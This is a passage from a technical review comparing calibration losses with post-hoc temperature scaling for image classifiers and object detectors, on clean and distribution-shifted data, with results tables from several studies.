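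Every penalty reduced ECE before temperature scaling. After scaling, cross-entropy had the lowest ECE on the three image datasets, although its leads over focal loss on SVHN and over label smoothing on CIFAR-100 were smaller than the variation between runs. The cross-entropy networks needed temperatures between 1.8 and 4.2. Most penalised networks needed a temperature close to 1, so scaling changed them little.

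Wang and colleagues also tried histogram binning, which replaces each confidence score with the validation accuracy of its bin. After this step, cross-entropy had the lowest mean ECE on all four datasets.

Choosing the penalty strength on test data makes the penalised networks look better calibrated than they should before scaling. It can also put them at a disadvantage after scaling, because the strength that gives the best raw confidence may not be the best one to combine with a temperature. On CIFAR-10, ECE after scaling was higher with stronger penalties. Focal loss with an exponent of 1 gave 0.84%, slightly below cross-entropy, while the chosen exponent of 3 gave 1.39%. With label smoothing, ECE rose from 1.5% at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ to 3.0% at $\varepsilon = 0.09$.

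### Lost information about difficulty

Temperature scaling can correct average confidence, but it has only one parameter to adjust. After scaling on CIFAR-10, the penalised networks were still overconfident on their least confident predictions. Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalties match average confidence to average accuracy without calibrating easy and hard images separately.

In an invented two-class test set, half of the images are easy and half are hard. Both networks classify 99% of the easy images and 81% of the hard ones correctly. The cross-entropy network has a confidence of 99.99% on the easy images and 94.8% on the hard ones, and a temperature of 2 lowers these to 99% and 81%, which match its accuracies. The penalised network has confidences of 92% and 88%. Their average already equals the overall accuracy of 90%, but the network is underconfident by 7 points on the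 easy images and overconfident by 7 points on the hard ones. Changing the temperature moves both confidences in the same direction, so no single temperature brings the average gap between confidence and accuracy in the two groups below 6.7 points.

Wang and colleagues tested whether penalties erase the difference between easy and hard examples. For each training image, they recorded the epoch after which the network always classified it correctly, which is a rough measure of difficulty because networks tend to learn hard images later. They then compared the largest logits of images learned early with those of images learned late. With cross-entropy, the logits covered a wide range and partly separated the two groups. The penalties, especially label smoothing and the logit penalty, bunched the logits together, and the two groups overlapped.

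A temperature below 1 would widen the narrow range again, so the harm comes from the overlap. The evidence for the overlap is visual and comes from training images. Overlap alone doesn't raise ECE. If the penalised network in the example gave every image exactly 90% confidence, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would no longer distinguish easy images from hard ones.

Wang and colleagues also followed the loss of information during training. At each epoch, they searched for the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on the test set, which removes any error from fitting the temperature on other data. With label smoothing, this lowest ECE began to rise around epoch 10 on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and after epoch 100 on CIFAR-100. Stronger smoothing made the rise earlier and larger. They suggest that the network starts to fit hard images at this stage while the penalty limits its confidence on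 easy ones, so hard and easy images become difficult to distinguish.

A more flexible correction might remove some of the remaining error. Komisarenko and Kull propose focal temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a temperature and then applies the confidence-raising map they derived from focal loss. The method fits both the temperature and the map's exponent on validation data, and it can be applied to a network trained with any loss. With three or more classes, the map differs enough from temperature scaling for the second parameter to help. The method still can't distinguish between images to which the network gives identical logits.

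### Inverse focal loss

If penalising confidence destroys useful information, rewarding it might preserve more. Wang and colleagues first tried negative strengths for label smoothing and the logit penalty, but even small ones led to very low accuracy or made training fail. They then proposed inverse focal loss, which multiplies the cross-entropy by $(1+p)^{\bar\gamma}$, where $p$ is the probability of the true class. At $\bar\gamma = 2$, its gradient is 3.2 times the cross-entropy gradient when $p = 0.9$ and 0.7 times when $p = 0.1$. AdaFocal later used this loss for underconfident bins.

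As expected, inverse focal loss usually made raw calibration worse. After temperature scaling, the best loss varied with the dataset. Inverse focal loss had a lower ECE than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Cross-entropy did well on SVHN, the easiest dataset, and ordinary focal loss with an exponent of 1 was best on 20 Newsgroups, which has the fewest training examples. There was no clear trend with histogram binning.

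Tao, Dong and Xu (2023), in *Dual Focal Loss for Calibration*, retested inverse focal loss on ten combinations of dataset and network, choosing $\bar\gamma$ on validation data. It had the best scaled ECE of the seven losses compared only for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. It had a lower ECE than scaled cross-entropy in six of the ten combinations, but ordinary focal loss beat it in eight.

Their own loss tries to avoid both overconfidence and underconfidence. It adds a rival probability $q$ to the focal weight, where $q$ is the largest class probability below that of the true class:

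$$L = -(1-p+q)^\gamma \ln p$$

When the true class has probability $p = 0.5$, ordinary focal loss gives an example the same weight however the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. With $\gamma = 2$, dual focal loss gives it a weight of 0.98 if the next most likely class is at 49% and 0.30 if that class is at 5%. The best temperature for dual focal loss was 1.0 in all ten combinations of network and dataset. Its ECE was always lower than that of temperature-scaled cross-entropy, for example 1.1% compared with 3.4% for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Because all the experiments used the same random seed, the smaller differences, such as 0.81% against 0.92% for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, are weak evidence.

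### The best strength when accuracy falls

Wang and colleagues trained networks on between 3,000 and 40,000 CIFAR-10 images and searched each time for the penalty strength with the lowest ECE. For all three penalties, the best strength fell as the training set grew and accuracy rose. This fits the identity above, since a less accurate network needs lower confidence.

Wang and colleagues left the effect of shift to future work, so what follows is an inference from the same reasoning. Shift lowers accuracy, so a penalty strength chosen on source data will usually be too weak for shifted data. A stronger penalty would help there but make the network underconfident on source data. In the invented example, the penalised network loses 5 points of confidence under shift, so to end at the correct 80% it would have to start at about 85% on source data, where its accuracy is 94%. A practitioner who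 picks the strength by its ECE on shifted data may therefore be choosing an amount of underconfidence that happens to match one particular shift.

The analogy is imperfect, because shrinking the training set changes what a network learns, while shift changes only the test data. Carrell, Mallinar and Lucas (2022) offer some support for it in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, where they found that networks are typically well calibrated on their training data, and that the extra calibration error on test data is no larger than the gap between training and test accuracy. If the same limit holds under shift, a fall in accuracy allows more miscalibration but doesn't determine how much will occur. The comparison by Roschewitz and colleagues, who applied post-hoc calibration to eight shifted datasets, is a direct test.

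### Why results for focal loss conflict

Mukhoti and colleagues found that focal loss still outperformed cross-entropy after temperature scaling in all eleven of their comparisons, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues found. General accounts of the field also disagree. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, write that modified training often outperforms temperature scaling. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *h-calibration*, point to many negative reports about modified training and add that it lowers accuracy.

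In the table, the ResNet-32 results come from Wang and colleagues and the ResNet-50 results from Mukhoti and colleagues.

| | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Training epochs | 200 | 350 |
| Weight decay | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| CIFAR-10 test error, cross-entropy / focal | 9.5% / 12.2% | 5.0% / 5.0% |
| CIFAR-100 test error, cross-entropy / focal | 35.4% / 39.6% | 23.3% / 23.2% |
| CIFAR-10 scaled ECE, cross-entropy / focal | 0.95% / 1.39% | 1.35% / 0.95% |
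| CIFAR-100 scaled ECE, cross-entropy / focal | 1.35% / 2.14% | 3.42% / 2.00% |

On CIFAR-100, the two studies report similar scaled errors for focal loss, 2.1% and 2.0%. Their results for cross-entropy differ, with a scaled error two and a half times as high in the ResNet-50.

Cross-entropy's lead after temperature scaling is probably not due only to the low accuracy of the ResNet-32 networks, which focal loss reduced further. Wang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-110 with smaller batches, which raised its accuracy with cross-entropy to 94.5% on CIFAR-10 and 75.3% on CIFAR-100. After scaling, its calibration error was still lower with cross-entropy than with focal loss, at 0.65% against 0.99% on CIFAR-10 and 1.61% against 1.81% on CIFAR-100.

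Mukhoti and colleagues also tuned differently, using the same focal schedule throughout. They report that choosing the temperature by validation ECE made the baselines stronger than fitting it by cross-entropy, so a badly fitted temperature is unlikely to explain their result. On CIFAR-10, their bootstrap intervals separated focal loss from most other losses more clearly before temperature scaling than after.

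Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each training step, is a better candidate. It was five times stronger in the ResNet-50, and later work shows that stronger weight decay harms cross-entropy networks after temperature scaling.

### Over-compressed features

In *Calibration Bottleneck*, Wang and Zhang (2024) studied how well networks can be recalibrated after training. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, raising the weight decay first lowered the raw ECE and then increased it. The ECE after temperature scaling kept rising, even as accuracy improved.

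They then compared several training methods on two networks, using commonly recommended strengths instead of tuned ones. Each cell gives the scaled ECE of both networks, averaged over five runs.

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.44 / 0.64% | 0.83 / 0.76% | 2.61 / 2.73% | 1.43 / 1.66% |
| Stronger weight decay | 0.77 / 1.01% | 1.03 / 1.03% | 4.60 / 4.04% | 1.66 / 2.68% |
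| Label smoothing | 0.96 / 1.71% | 1.46 / 1.54% | 4.41 / 5.08% | 1.88 / 3.88% |
| Focal loss | 0.59 / 1.22% | 1.13 / 1.12% | 1.19 / 1.13% | 2.50 / 2.62% |
| Maximum mean calibration error | 0.93 / 1.17% | 1.06 / 1.56% | 2.28 / 2.10% | 1.19 / 1.30% |

Label smoothing did worse than cross-entropy on every dataset. Focal loss did worse on three datasets but much better on CIFAR-100, although the cross-entropy networks had the weaker weight decay of 0.0001. Weight decay can therefore explain only part of the disagreement over focal loss. Wang and Zhang say the maximum mean calibration error penalty significantly harms recalibration, but in their results it beat cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

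To locate the damage inside the network, they proceeded as follows:

1. They froze a trained network up to a given layer.
2. They trained a simple linear classifier on that layer's features.
3. They scaled this classifier with its own temperature and measured its accuracy and ECE.
4. They repeated this for layers from the bottom of the network to the top.

Accuracy rose steadily with depth. The scaled ECE fell at first, then climbed sharply in the last few layers. In the ResNet-18, going from layer 15 to layer 17 added only 0.14 points of accuracy but raised the scaled ECE considerably. Penalised networks, including those trained with label smoothing and focal loss, showed a similar pattern, though it was weaker on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100.

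Wang and Zhang attribute the rise to over-compression, meaning that the top layers discard details of the image that don't help to name its class. They trained small decoders to reconstruct the input image from each layer's features. The reconstruction error rose sharply in the same top layers where the scaled ECE rose, and it rose more with stronger weight decay. To test whether this correlation was causal, they used a training method that freezes the network in stages from the top down, which leaves the top layers less time to compress. In two comparisons with ordinary training at the same weight decay, the method reduced the scaled ECE on CIFAR-100 from 4.60% to 0.93% and from 4.04% to 1.09%, while accuracy fell by 1.8 and 3.9 points. This supports their explanation but doesn't isolate compression, since freezing layers changes other aspects of training too.

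The scaled ECE also got worse over the course of training. This may be another reason why cross-entropy did badly in the comparison by Mukhoti and colleagues, which trained for 350 epochs instead of 200. Stopping earlier is not a good remedy, because when they selected the epoch with the lowest validation ECE, the cross-entropy network was better calibrated on test images but made many more errors.

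### Object detectors

In object detection, training-time calibration had seemed clearly better than temperature scaling until *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the comparison. A detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a class and a confidence. A common calibration measure, the detection ECE, compares confidence with the share of detections that are correct. A detection usually counts as correct if the area its box shares with a real object of the right class is at least half of their combined area.

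Earlier studies had made the mistake of fitting the temperature on one dataset and testing it on another. Kuzucu and colleagues deliberately did the same with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing function from raw to corrected confidence. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, a standard transformer-based detector had a detection ECE of 12.8%, and Cal-DETR, a version trained for calibration, had 8.7%. Isotonic regression raised the standard detector's ECE to 14.2% when fitted on a different image collection, but lowered it to 1.3% when fitted on held-out COCO images.

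Two other choices had favoured Cal-DETR. It beat temperature scaling when the evaluation ignored detections below 30% confidence, the usual cut-off, but lost at every other cut-off. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, earlier work had trained the standard detector too briefly and on images too small. With better training, that detector's detection ECE fell from 13.8% to 2.9%, below Cal-DETR's 4.0%.

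Kuzucu and colleagues then tested the methods under shift on four datasets. COCO-C and Cityscapes-C contain artificially corrupted images, Foggy Cityscapes adds fog, and Obj45K consists of natural photographs from another collection. The researchers fitted all post-hoc corrections on source data, including Platt scaling, which multiplies the logit by one fitted number and adds another. They used a stricter measure that compares confidence with the overlap between the predicted and the real box.

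| Method | COCO | COCO-C | Obj45K | Cityscapes | Cityscapes-C | Foggy Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard detector | 12.7% | 14.6% | 16.4% | 20.3% | 21.4% | 18.5% |
| Margin-based smoothing | 16.5% | 16.8% | 17.3% | – | – | – |
| Cal-DETR | 11.6% | 13.8% | 18.8% | 21.3% | 23.0% | 20.0% |
| Platt scaling | 9.6% | 12.8% | 17.0% | 9.6% | 17.7% | 11.3% |
| Isotonic regression | 7.7% | 10.7% | 17.2% | 9.0% | 16.4% | 10.0% |

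Post-hoc calibration still performed best on corrupted and foggy images, although its error grew. On Obj45K, both corrections were slightly worse than the uncorrected standard detector, and Cal-DETR was worse still. By a second measure, the average gap between confidence and overlap for individual detections, isotonic regression was better than the standard detector on Obj45K (33.3% against 35.8%) but marginally worse on Cityscapes-C. These tests compared a corrected standard detector with uncorrected penalised detectors, so they don't show whether the two approaches work better together.

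*Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) concludes that calibration during training is worthwhile only if it targets something that later rescaling cannot recover. Its example is detecting tiny people in infrared drone images. If a predicted box is off by two pixels, the overlap is 90% for a person 40 pixels wide but only 33% for one 4 pixels wide, so a nearly perfect detection of a tiny person counts as an error. A calibration loss that relies on this overlap-based label trains the detector towards the wrong confidence. The proposed loss therefore judges correctness with a similarity measure that does not depend on object size.

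## Calibration on corrupted and naturally shifted images

On shifted images, networks trained with a calibration loss usually have a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than networks trained with plain cross-entropy. Most of this difference disappears when the cross-entropy network gets a post-hoc correction. In the broadest test, which covered 420 models and eight tasks, no loss consistently had a lower ECE than cross-entropy after correction, though a few did on artificially corrupted images.

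### The accuracy-versus-uncertainty penalty at five severities

Krishnan and Tickoo's penalty favours predictions that are certain when right and uncertain when wrong. They tested it on CIFAR-10-C with an ordinary 20-layer residual network, trained once with cross-entropy alone and once with the penalty added. As a post-hoc alternative, they fitted a temperature to the cross-entropy network by minimising the same penalty on held-out clean images. The table gives the ECE averaged over 16 types of corruption, with the clean test set as severity 0.

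| Severity | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with fitted temperature | Cross-entropy plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | 2.1% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 9.8% | 4.3% | 5.7% |
| 2 | 13.9% | 7.3% | 8.4% |
| 3 | 18.3% | 11.8% | 11.4% |
| 4 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 31.5% | 27.7% | 23.2% |

Compared with plain cross-entropy, the penalty lowers ECE by 1.2 points on clean images and by 8.3 points at severity 5. Temperature scaling achieves much of this reduction. Up to severity 2, the temperature-scaled network is better calibrated than the penalised one. From severity 3 onward, the penalised network is better calibrated, and at severity 5 its ECE is 4.5 points lower.

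This late lead may mean that the penalised network's confidence falls further as the images get harder, which is the penalty's purpose, or only that the network starts out slightly underconfident. The ECE values fit both explanations. The penalty may also have changed accuracy on corrupted images, which would change ECE even if confidence stayed the same.

Krishnan and Tickoo's main experiments used stochastic variational inference and averaged the predictions from several draws from the learned distribution over the weights. With the penalty, these networks had the lowest ECE of all methods tested at the higher severities, on both CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. The other methods included an ensemble, which was about as accurate, and a temperature-scaled version of the same kind of network without the penalty. This is better evidence that the penalty does more than lower confidence everywhere.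 The benefit may not carry over to ordinary networks, where Karandikar and colleagues found that the original penalty led to poor calibration.

### Soft calibration penalties on corrupted images

Karandikar and colleagues compared their soft-binned ECE and soft accuracy-versus-uncertainty penalties with older losses on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, using a wide residual network. On clean CIFAR-10, focal loss alone had an ECE of 5.5%, compared with 2.0% for temperature-scaled cross-entropy, 1.6% for cross-entropy with the maximum mean calibration error (MMCE) penalty and 1.2% for focal loss with soft-binned ECE. These values were calculated by squaring the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging. On corrupted images, focal loss and MMCE had the lowest ECE, ahead of the soft penalties that had beaten them on clean images. The losses designed for calibration also beat temperature-scaled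 cross-entropy there.

The reversal for focal loss seems to come from a fixed offset in confidence. The focal network was underconfident on clean CIFAR-100, and adding either soft penalty corrected this. The correction helped on clean images but removed the underconfidence that helps when accuracy falls. This explanation fits MMCE less well, because the network trained with cross-entropy and MMCE was still somewhat overconfident on clean CIFAR-100.

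On ImageNet, the soft accuracy-versus-uncertainty penalty gave the lowest ECE on three shifted test sets:

- ImageNet-v2, a set of newly collected photographs
- ImageNet-C, with artificial corruptions
- ImageNet-R, with paintings, cartoons and other renderings

The ECEs of the four losses differed by less than about two points on each set, and all were 22% or higher on ImageNet-R. The penalised network's ECE was already 1.6 points lower than that of cross-entropy on clean images, so the gap grew little if at all under shift. The comparison also used cross-entropy without temperature scaling, although scaling alone had lowered its ECE on clean images to the level of the penalised network.

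Karandikar and colleagues conclude that training for calibration keeps models better calibrated under shift than post-hoc correction does. They do not recommend a particular loss, because the best one differed between datasets.

Another of their results weakens the case against post-hoc correction. They fitted the temperature by minimising soft-binned ECE instead of cross-entropy. For most combinations of dataset and loss, this gave a lower ECE on corrupted images than ordinary temperature scaling, and the improvement was similar at every severity. The two methods use the same network and differ only in the temperature, so the whole gain comes from a change in overall confidence. Ordinary temperature scaling is therefore not the strongest post-hoc method to compare with a calibration loss.

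### Smoothing by adversarial robustness

Plain label smoothing softens every training label by the same amount, but Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, soften some labels more than others. An adversarial attack searches for a tiny change to an image that changes the network's prediction. Images that need only a very small change lie close to the boundary between two classes, so a good network should be unsure about them.

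Qin and colleagues used adversarial attacks to find how small a change to each test image would alter the model's prediction. They then divided the test images of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet into ten equal groups by the size of that change. Confidence exceeded accuracy in every group, and the gap was generally largest for the images that needed the smallest changes. The exception was ImageNet, where that group was fairly well calibrated. They suggest that ImageNet's larger training set reduces overfitting.

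Their training method uses the same grouping:

1. Train a network with ordinary labels, then attack all training and validation images to measure how fragile each one is.
2. Sort the training and validation sets by fragility and split each into ten equal groups.
3. Train a new network, starting from one-hot labels.
4. After each epoch, subtract accuracy from mean confidence in every validation group. Multiply the difference by a small step size and lower the true-class label of the matching training group by the result.

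A step size of 0.005 lowers the label of a group with 90% confidence and 70% accuracy by 0.001 per epoch. If the 20-point gap stayed the same for 200 epochs, the label would fall from 1 to 0.8. Plain label smoothing at $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the best value on the CIFAR-10 validation set, gives every image a label of 0.982. Grouping the training images by confidence would be simpler but doesn't work, because the network is close to 100% confident on nearly all of them.

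The table gives the mean ECE on corrupted images, from a 29-layer residual network for CIFAR-10-C and a 101-layer one for ImageNet-C.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 16.7% | 10.7% |
| Label smoothing | 10.1% | 8.1% |
| Adaptive smoothing, one group | 9.6% | 8.0% |
| Adaptive smoothing, ten groups | 6.4% | 6.9% |

The comparison between one group and ten is one of the clearest signs that a training method can make confidence respond to shift. Both versions adjust the labels until confidence matches accuracy on clean validation images, so there is no obvious reason for either to be more underconfident before the shift. In a wide residual network, ECE on clean CIFAR-10 was 1.2% with one group and 0.6% with ten, but sorting the images by fragility lowered ECE on CIFAR-10-C by 3.2 points. Qin and colleagues explain that fragile training images tend to be outliers,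 so a network that learns to be less sure of them also becomes less sure of corrupted images.

The table has no temperature-scaled network. Qin and colleagues included one in a separate test on CIFAR-100, where every method was about 79% accurate on clean images and about 52% accurate on corrupted ones.

| Method | ECE, clean | ECE, corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.3% | 14.0% |
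| Label smoothing | 2.8% | 16.3% |
| Adaptive smoothing, fragility measured once | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| Adaptive smoothing, fragility updated in training | 2.3% | 13.2% |

Label smoothing gives a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than temperature scaling on clean images but a higher one on corrupted images. Its ECE grows by 13.5 points under corruption, slightly more than the 12.1 points for plain cross-entropy, so smoothing did not make this network's confidence follow its accuracy. Adaptive smoothing matches temperature scaling on corrupted images if the fragility scores come from one earlier network. If the attacks are repeated during training, its ECE is 0.8 points lower than that of temperature scaling, but training takes much more computing time.

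### New photographs of familiar classes

A network in use is more likely to receive ordinary photographs that differ slightly from its training data than corrupted images. Researchers built CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2 and ImageNet-v2 by repeating the collection process of the original test sets, but networks make many more errors on the new sets. In *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement* (Singh, Bay and colleagues, 2021), the accuracy of a 16-layer VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy fell from 93.7% on the original test set to 85.9% on CIFAR-10.1 and 80.6% on CIFAR-10.2. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 75.8% on ImageNet to 63.2% on ImageNet-v2.

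They measured both ECE and the AUROC for separating correct predictions from errors by confidence. Each cell gives ECE first and AUROC second.

| Test set | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Entropy penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.80% / 90.9% | 3.86% / 76.0% | 4.32% / 88.3% | 3.48% / 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 11.28% / 86.2% | 6.84% / 77.4% | 10.16% / 84.3% | 10.51% / 80.6% |
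| CIFAR-10.2 | 16.32% / 83.4% | 11.26% / 74.1% | 15.60% / 81.9% | 14.61% / 77.7% |
| ImageNet | 3.37% / 86.8% | 5.86% / 85.1% | 2.02% / 86.4% | 8.21% / 85.2% |
| ImageNet-v2 | 8.12% / 85.0% | 3.57% / 83.7% | 4.54% / 85.3% | 4.80% / 83.1% |

Every other loss had a lower ECE than cross-entropy on all three new test sets. Label smoothing's ECE was 0.9 points lower than cross-entropy's on the original CIFAR-10 test set and 4.4 points lower on CIFAR-10.1. Focal loss's advantage shrank from 1.3 points to 0.8, so its lower ECE on CIFAR-10.1 is not evidence of robustness.

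Label smoothing had lower ECE than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10.1, but its confidence was worse at separating correct predictions from errors. A random correct prediction had higher confidence than a random error 77% of the time (the AUROC), compared with 86% for cross-entropy. The cross-entropy network would therefore be better for deciding which doubtful images to pass to a person, even though its confidence is further from its accuracy. The shift did not cause label smoothing's lower AUROC, because the gap was already 15 points on the original test set and narrowed to 9 points on CIFAR-10.1.

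Singh and colleagues report an accuracy of 81.05% for focal loss on both CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2. The CIFAR-10.1 value looks like a copying error, because the focal network's Brier score on that dataset is 0.25, almost the same as that of the cross-entropy network, which has an accuracy of 85.9%. On CIFAR-10.2, where 81.05% is plausible, the focal network's Brier score is 0.33.

On the original ImageNet test set, label smoothing and focal loss had a higher ECE than cross-entropy, but on ImageNet-v2 both had a lower one. Their ECE fell as the images got harder, as happens when a network starts out underconfident. If the label-smoothed network was underconfident in every bin, its mean confidence on the original test set was about 70%, 6 points below its accuracy. Its accuracy was 12.5 points lower on ImageNet-v2, which brought accuracy and confidence closer together. On a test set with a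 smaller drop in accuracy, the same network could have had a higher ECE than cross-entropy.

Focal loss also had a slightly worse Brier score than cross-entropy on ImageNet-v2 (0.51 versus 0.50) and lower accuracy, so its probabilities were worse overall despite the lower ECE. The entropy penalty did better. It had the lowest ECE on the original ImageNet test set, and on ImageNet-v2 it nearly halved the ECE of cross-entropy without lowering AUROC. However, Singh and colleagues reported no repeated runs for ImageNet and did not give each network its own temperature.

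### Eight tasks with natural shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues ran a large-scale comparison that had been missing. They tested five training losses in combination with ten post-hoc corrections on natural shifts, because results on artificial corruptions do not always hold for realistic shifts.

| Task | Classes | Source data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 17 | photographs of living things | other subgroups of the same classes |
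| Entity30 | 30 | photographs | other subgroups of the same classes |
| Wildlife cameras | 182 | photographs from one set of places | photographs from other places |
| DomainNet | 345 | photographs | clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick drawings |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | one collection | a second collection |
| Retinal images | 5 | one collection | two collections from other countries |
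| Mammograms | 4 | one scanner | five other scanners and a second image type |
| Tissue slides | 2 | three hospitals | two other hospitals |

Roschewitz and colleagues compared five losses: plain cross-entropy, label smoothing, the entropy penalty, label smoothing combined with the entropy penalty, and focal loss with the schedule from Mukhoti and colleagues. They trained 240 models from scratch, using six architectures with each loss on every task. The other 180 models started from pretrained foundation models.

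The penalty strengths were the same on every task and were chosen for the best average calibration on source data. Tuning on the shifted data would have produced lower errors, but practitioners rarely have labelled shifted data in advance. The experiment therefore tests how well each loss works on a new problem with default settings, rather than the best it could do.

Without post-hoc correction, label smoothing combined with the entropy penalty had the lowest shifted ECE on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On Living17 and Entity30, its ECE was half that of cross-entropy. Neither penalty alone was as consistent. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, was similar for all losses, so the combination's better scores did not come from fewer errors.

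The combination also lowers confidence the most. With ten classes, label smoothing alone would need an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.09 instead of 0.05 to lower it as much. Roschewitz and colleagues did not match the losses for strength, so the combination may have performed best because it was stronger, and a single, stronger penalty might have done as well.

After post-hoc correction, the differences between losses mostly vanished. No calibration loss consistently beat cross-entropy on shifted data with any correction. A statistical test ranked all combinations of loss and correction across architectures and tasks, and for nearly every correction it found no significant difference between the losses. A test with so many combinations can miss small differences, but it would probably have detected a lead as large as the one the two combined penalties had before correction.

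Wang and colleagues found that calibration losses harm later correction on source data. Roschewitz and colleagues did not confirm this on shifted data, where the penalised networks were neither consistently better nor consistently worse than the cross-entropy network after scaling. They advise practitioners who can apply a post-hoc correction to skip calibration losses, and those who can't to combine label smoothing with the entropy penalty. Their study did not include MMCE, the soft penalties or adaptive smoothing.

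### Unrelated images in the calibration set

The best correction for single networks used images that had nothing to do with the task. For temperature scaling, the procedure is as follows:

1. Take the held-out source images with their labels.
2. Add photographs from Textures, a collection of surface patterns, until they number about a tenth of the source images.
3. Give each added photograph a uniform label, with the same probability for every class.
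4. Choose the temperature with the lowest cross-entropy on the combined set.

For an image with a uniform label, cross-entropy never increases when the temperature rises, so the added images can only raise the fitted temperature and lower confidence on every image. Suppose a two-class network has the same confidence on all images, including the textures, and classifies 900 of 1,000 source images correctly. Ordinary temperature scaling sets its confidence to 90%. With 100 textures added, each labeled half one class and half the other, the confidence that minimizes cross-entropy is 950/1,100, or 86.4%. The network is then underconfident by 3.6 points on source data. If a shift lowers accuracy to 80% and leaves confidence unchanged, the network is overconfident by 6.4 points instead of 10.

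The results of Roschewitz and colleagues fit this arithmetic. Corrections fitted with the extra images had the lowest shifted ECE and Brier score, whatever the training loss. Better calibration on shifted data came with worse calibration on source data on several tasks, including both sets of photographs with new subgroups, the chest X-rays, the retinal images and the tissue slides. The texture photographs helped on medical images as well as on everyday photographs, although they look much less like medical images. A one-tenth share of extra images was a good compromise on most tasks, but the best share varied.

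More elaborate corrections try to adapt to each image. Energy-based scaling computes a score from the logits, $-\ln\sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is low when at least one logit is large. It fits one bell curve to the scores of correctly classified images and another to the scores of misclassified and unrelated images. It then adjusts the temperature for each new image according to how well its score fits the two curves. In principle, this could lower confidence on shifted images without changing it on source images. In the tests, a single temperature fitted with the texture photographs did at least as well. When two corrections both used unrelated images, their results did not differ significantly.

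Density-aware calibration changes the temperature according to how far an image's features lie from known examples. It helped substantially on mammograms, worsened some corrections on tissue slides and made little difference on Living17, Entity30 and the chest X-rays.

The statistical test also showed no significant difference between the uncorrected networks trained with both penalties and any network corrected with unrelated images. The penalties can change every weight during training, but a temperature fitted with texture photographs lowers shifted ECE by a similar amount by changing one number, and it worsens calibration on source data to a similar degree. This is strong evidence that the usual benefit of these penalties on shifted images comes from lower overall confidence.

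### Fine-tuned foundation models

Roschewitz and colleagues repeated the comparison with networks that started from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad image collections. They used four general models (DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and a masked autoencoder) on all tasks, plus BiomedCLIP on the medical tasks.

Without correction, the two penalties together had the lowest ECE on shifted data on six of eight tasks, but again they often worsened calibration on source data. Temperature scaling with unrelated images gave the best average of source and shifted calibration on six of the eight tasks.

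Pretraining affected calibration more than the choice of loss did. Under shift, the fine-tuned networks were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch with cross-entropy, even when the latter also used energy-based scaling. The gain was largest in the Brier score, partly because the fine-tuned networks were more accurate. Network size does not explain the gain, because larger networks trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated than smaller ones, and a Vision Transformer initialized from DINOv2 was better calibrated than one of the same size trained from scratch.

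The satellite study by Lehmann and colleagues limits how far this result extends. They kept 16 pretrained networks frozen and trained only a linear classifier on the features. Under simulated cloud, the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images became more overconfident than those pretrained on ordinary photographs. This compares two kinds of pretraining, so it does not contradict the benefit of pretraining itself. The only untrained network, which used random filters, had the highest ECE under the heaviest cloud, at 82%.

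Measurements by Lehmann and colleagues also suggest why confidence can stay high. They compared each network's features on clean and corrupted images with a similarity score that equals 1 when the arrangement of the images relative to each other is unchanged. Features moved less in networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images, which had an average score of 0.82, than in those pretrained on ordinary photographs, which averaged 0.61. The confidence of the satellite and aerial networks hardly responded to the corruption, although their features lost just as much information about the class. These networks also made more confident errors on images whose features had moved a lot, at 14% of images compared with 6%. Lehmann and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because the evidence is correlational.

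If the hypothesis is right, a training penalty that lowers the logits but leaves the features insensitive to corruption can't make confidence fall when accuracy does. Adaptive smoothing might avoid this problem because it requires the network to distinguish fragile images from robust ones, but none of these studies tested whether it does.

Calibration on clean images poorly predicted calibration under shift. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the 16 networks by ECE on clean images and again under moderately severe cloud. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07 between the two ECE rankings and 0.39 between the corresponding accuracy rankings. The study compared networks, not losses, but the reversals in the results of Karandikar and colleagues and Singh and colleagues suggest that choosing a loss by its ECE on source data is as risky as choosing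 a network that way.

### Ensembles

Averaging several networks lowers confidence where they disagree. Suppose three networks each have 90% confidence in a two-class task. When all three agree, their average is also 90%, and when one predicts the other class, it is (90 + 90 + 10)/3, or 63%. If one network disagrees with the other two on 5% of source images and 30% of shifted images, mean confidence falls from 89% to 82%, even though each network is as confident as before. Applying a fixed temperature to one network can't produce this drop.

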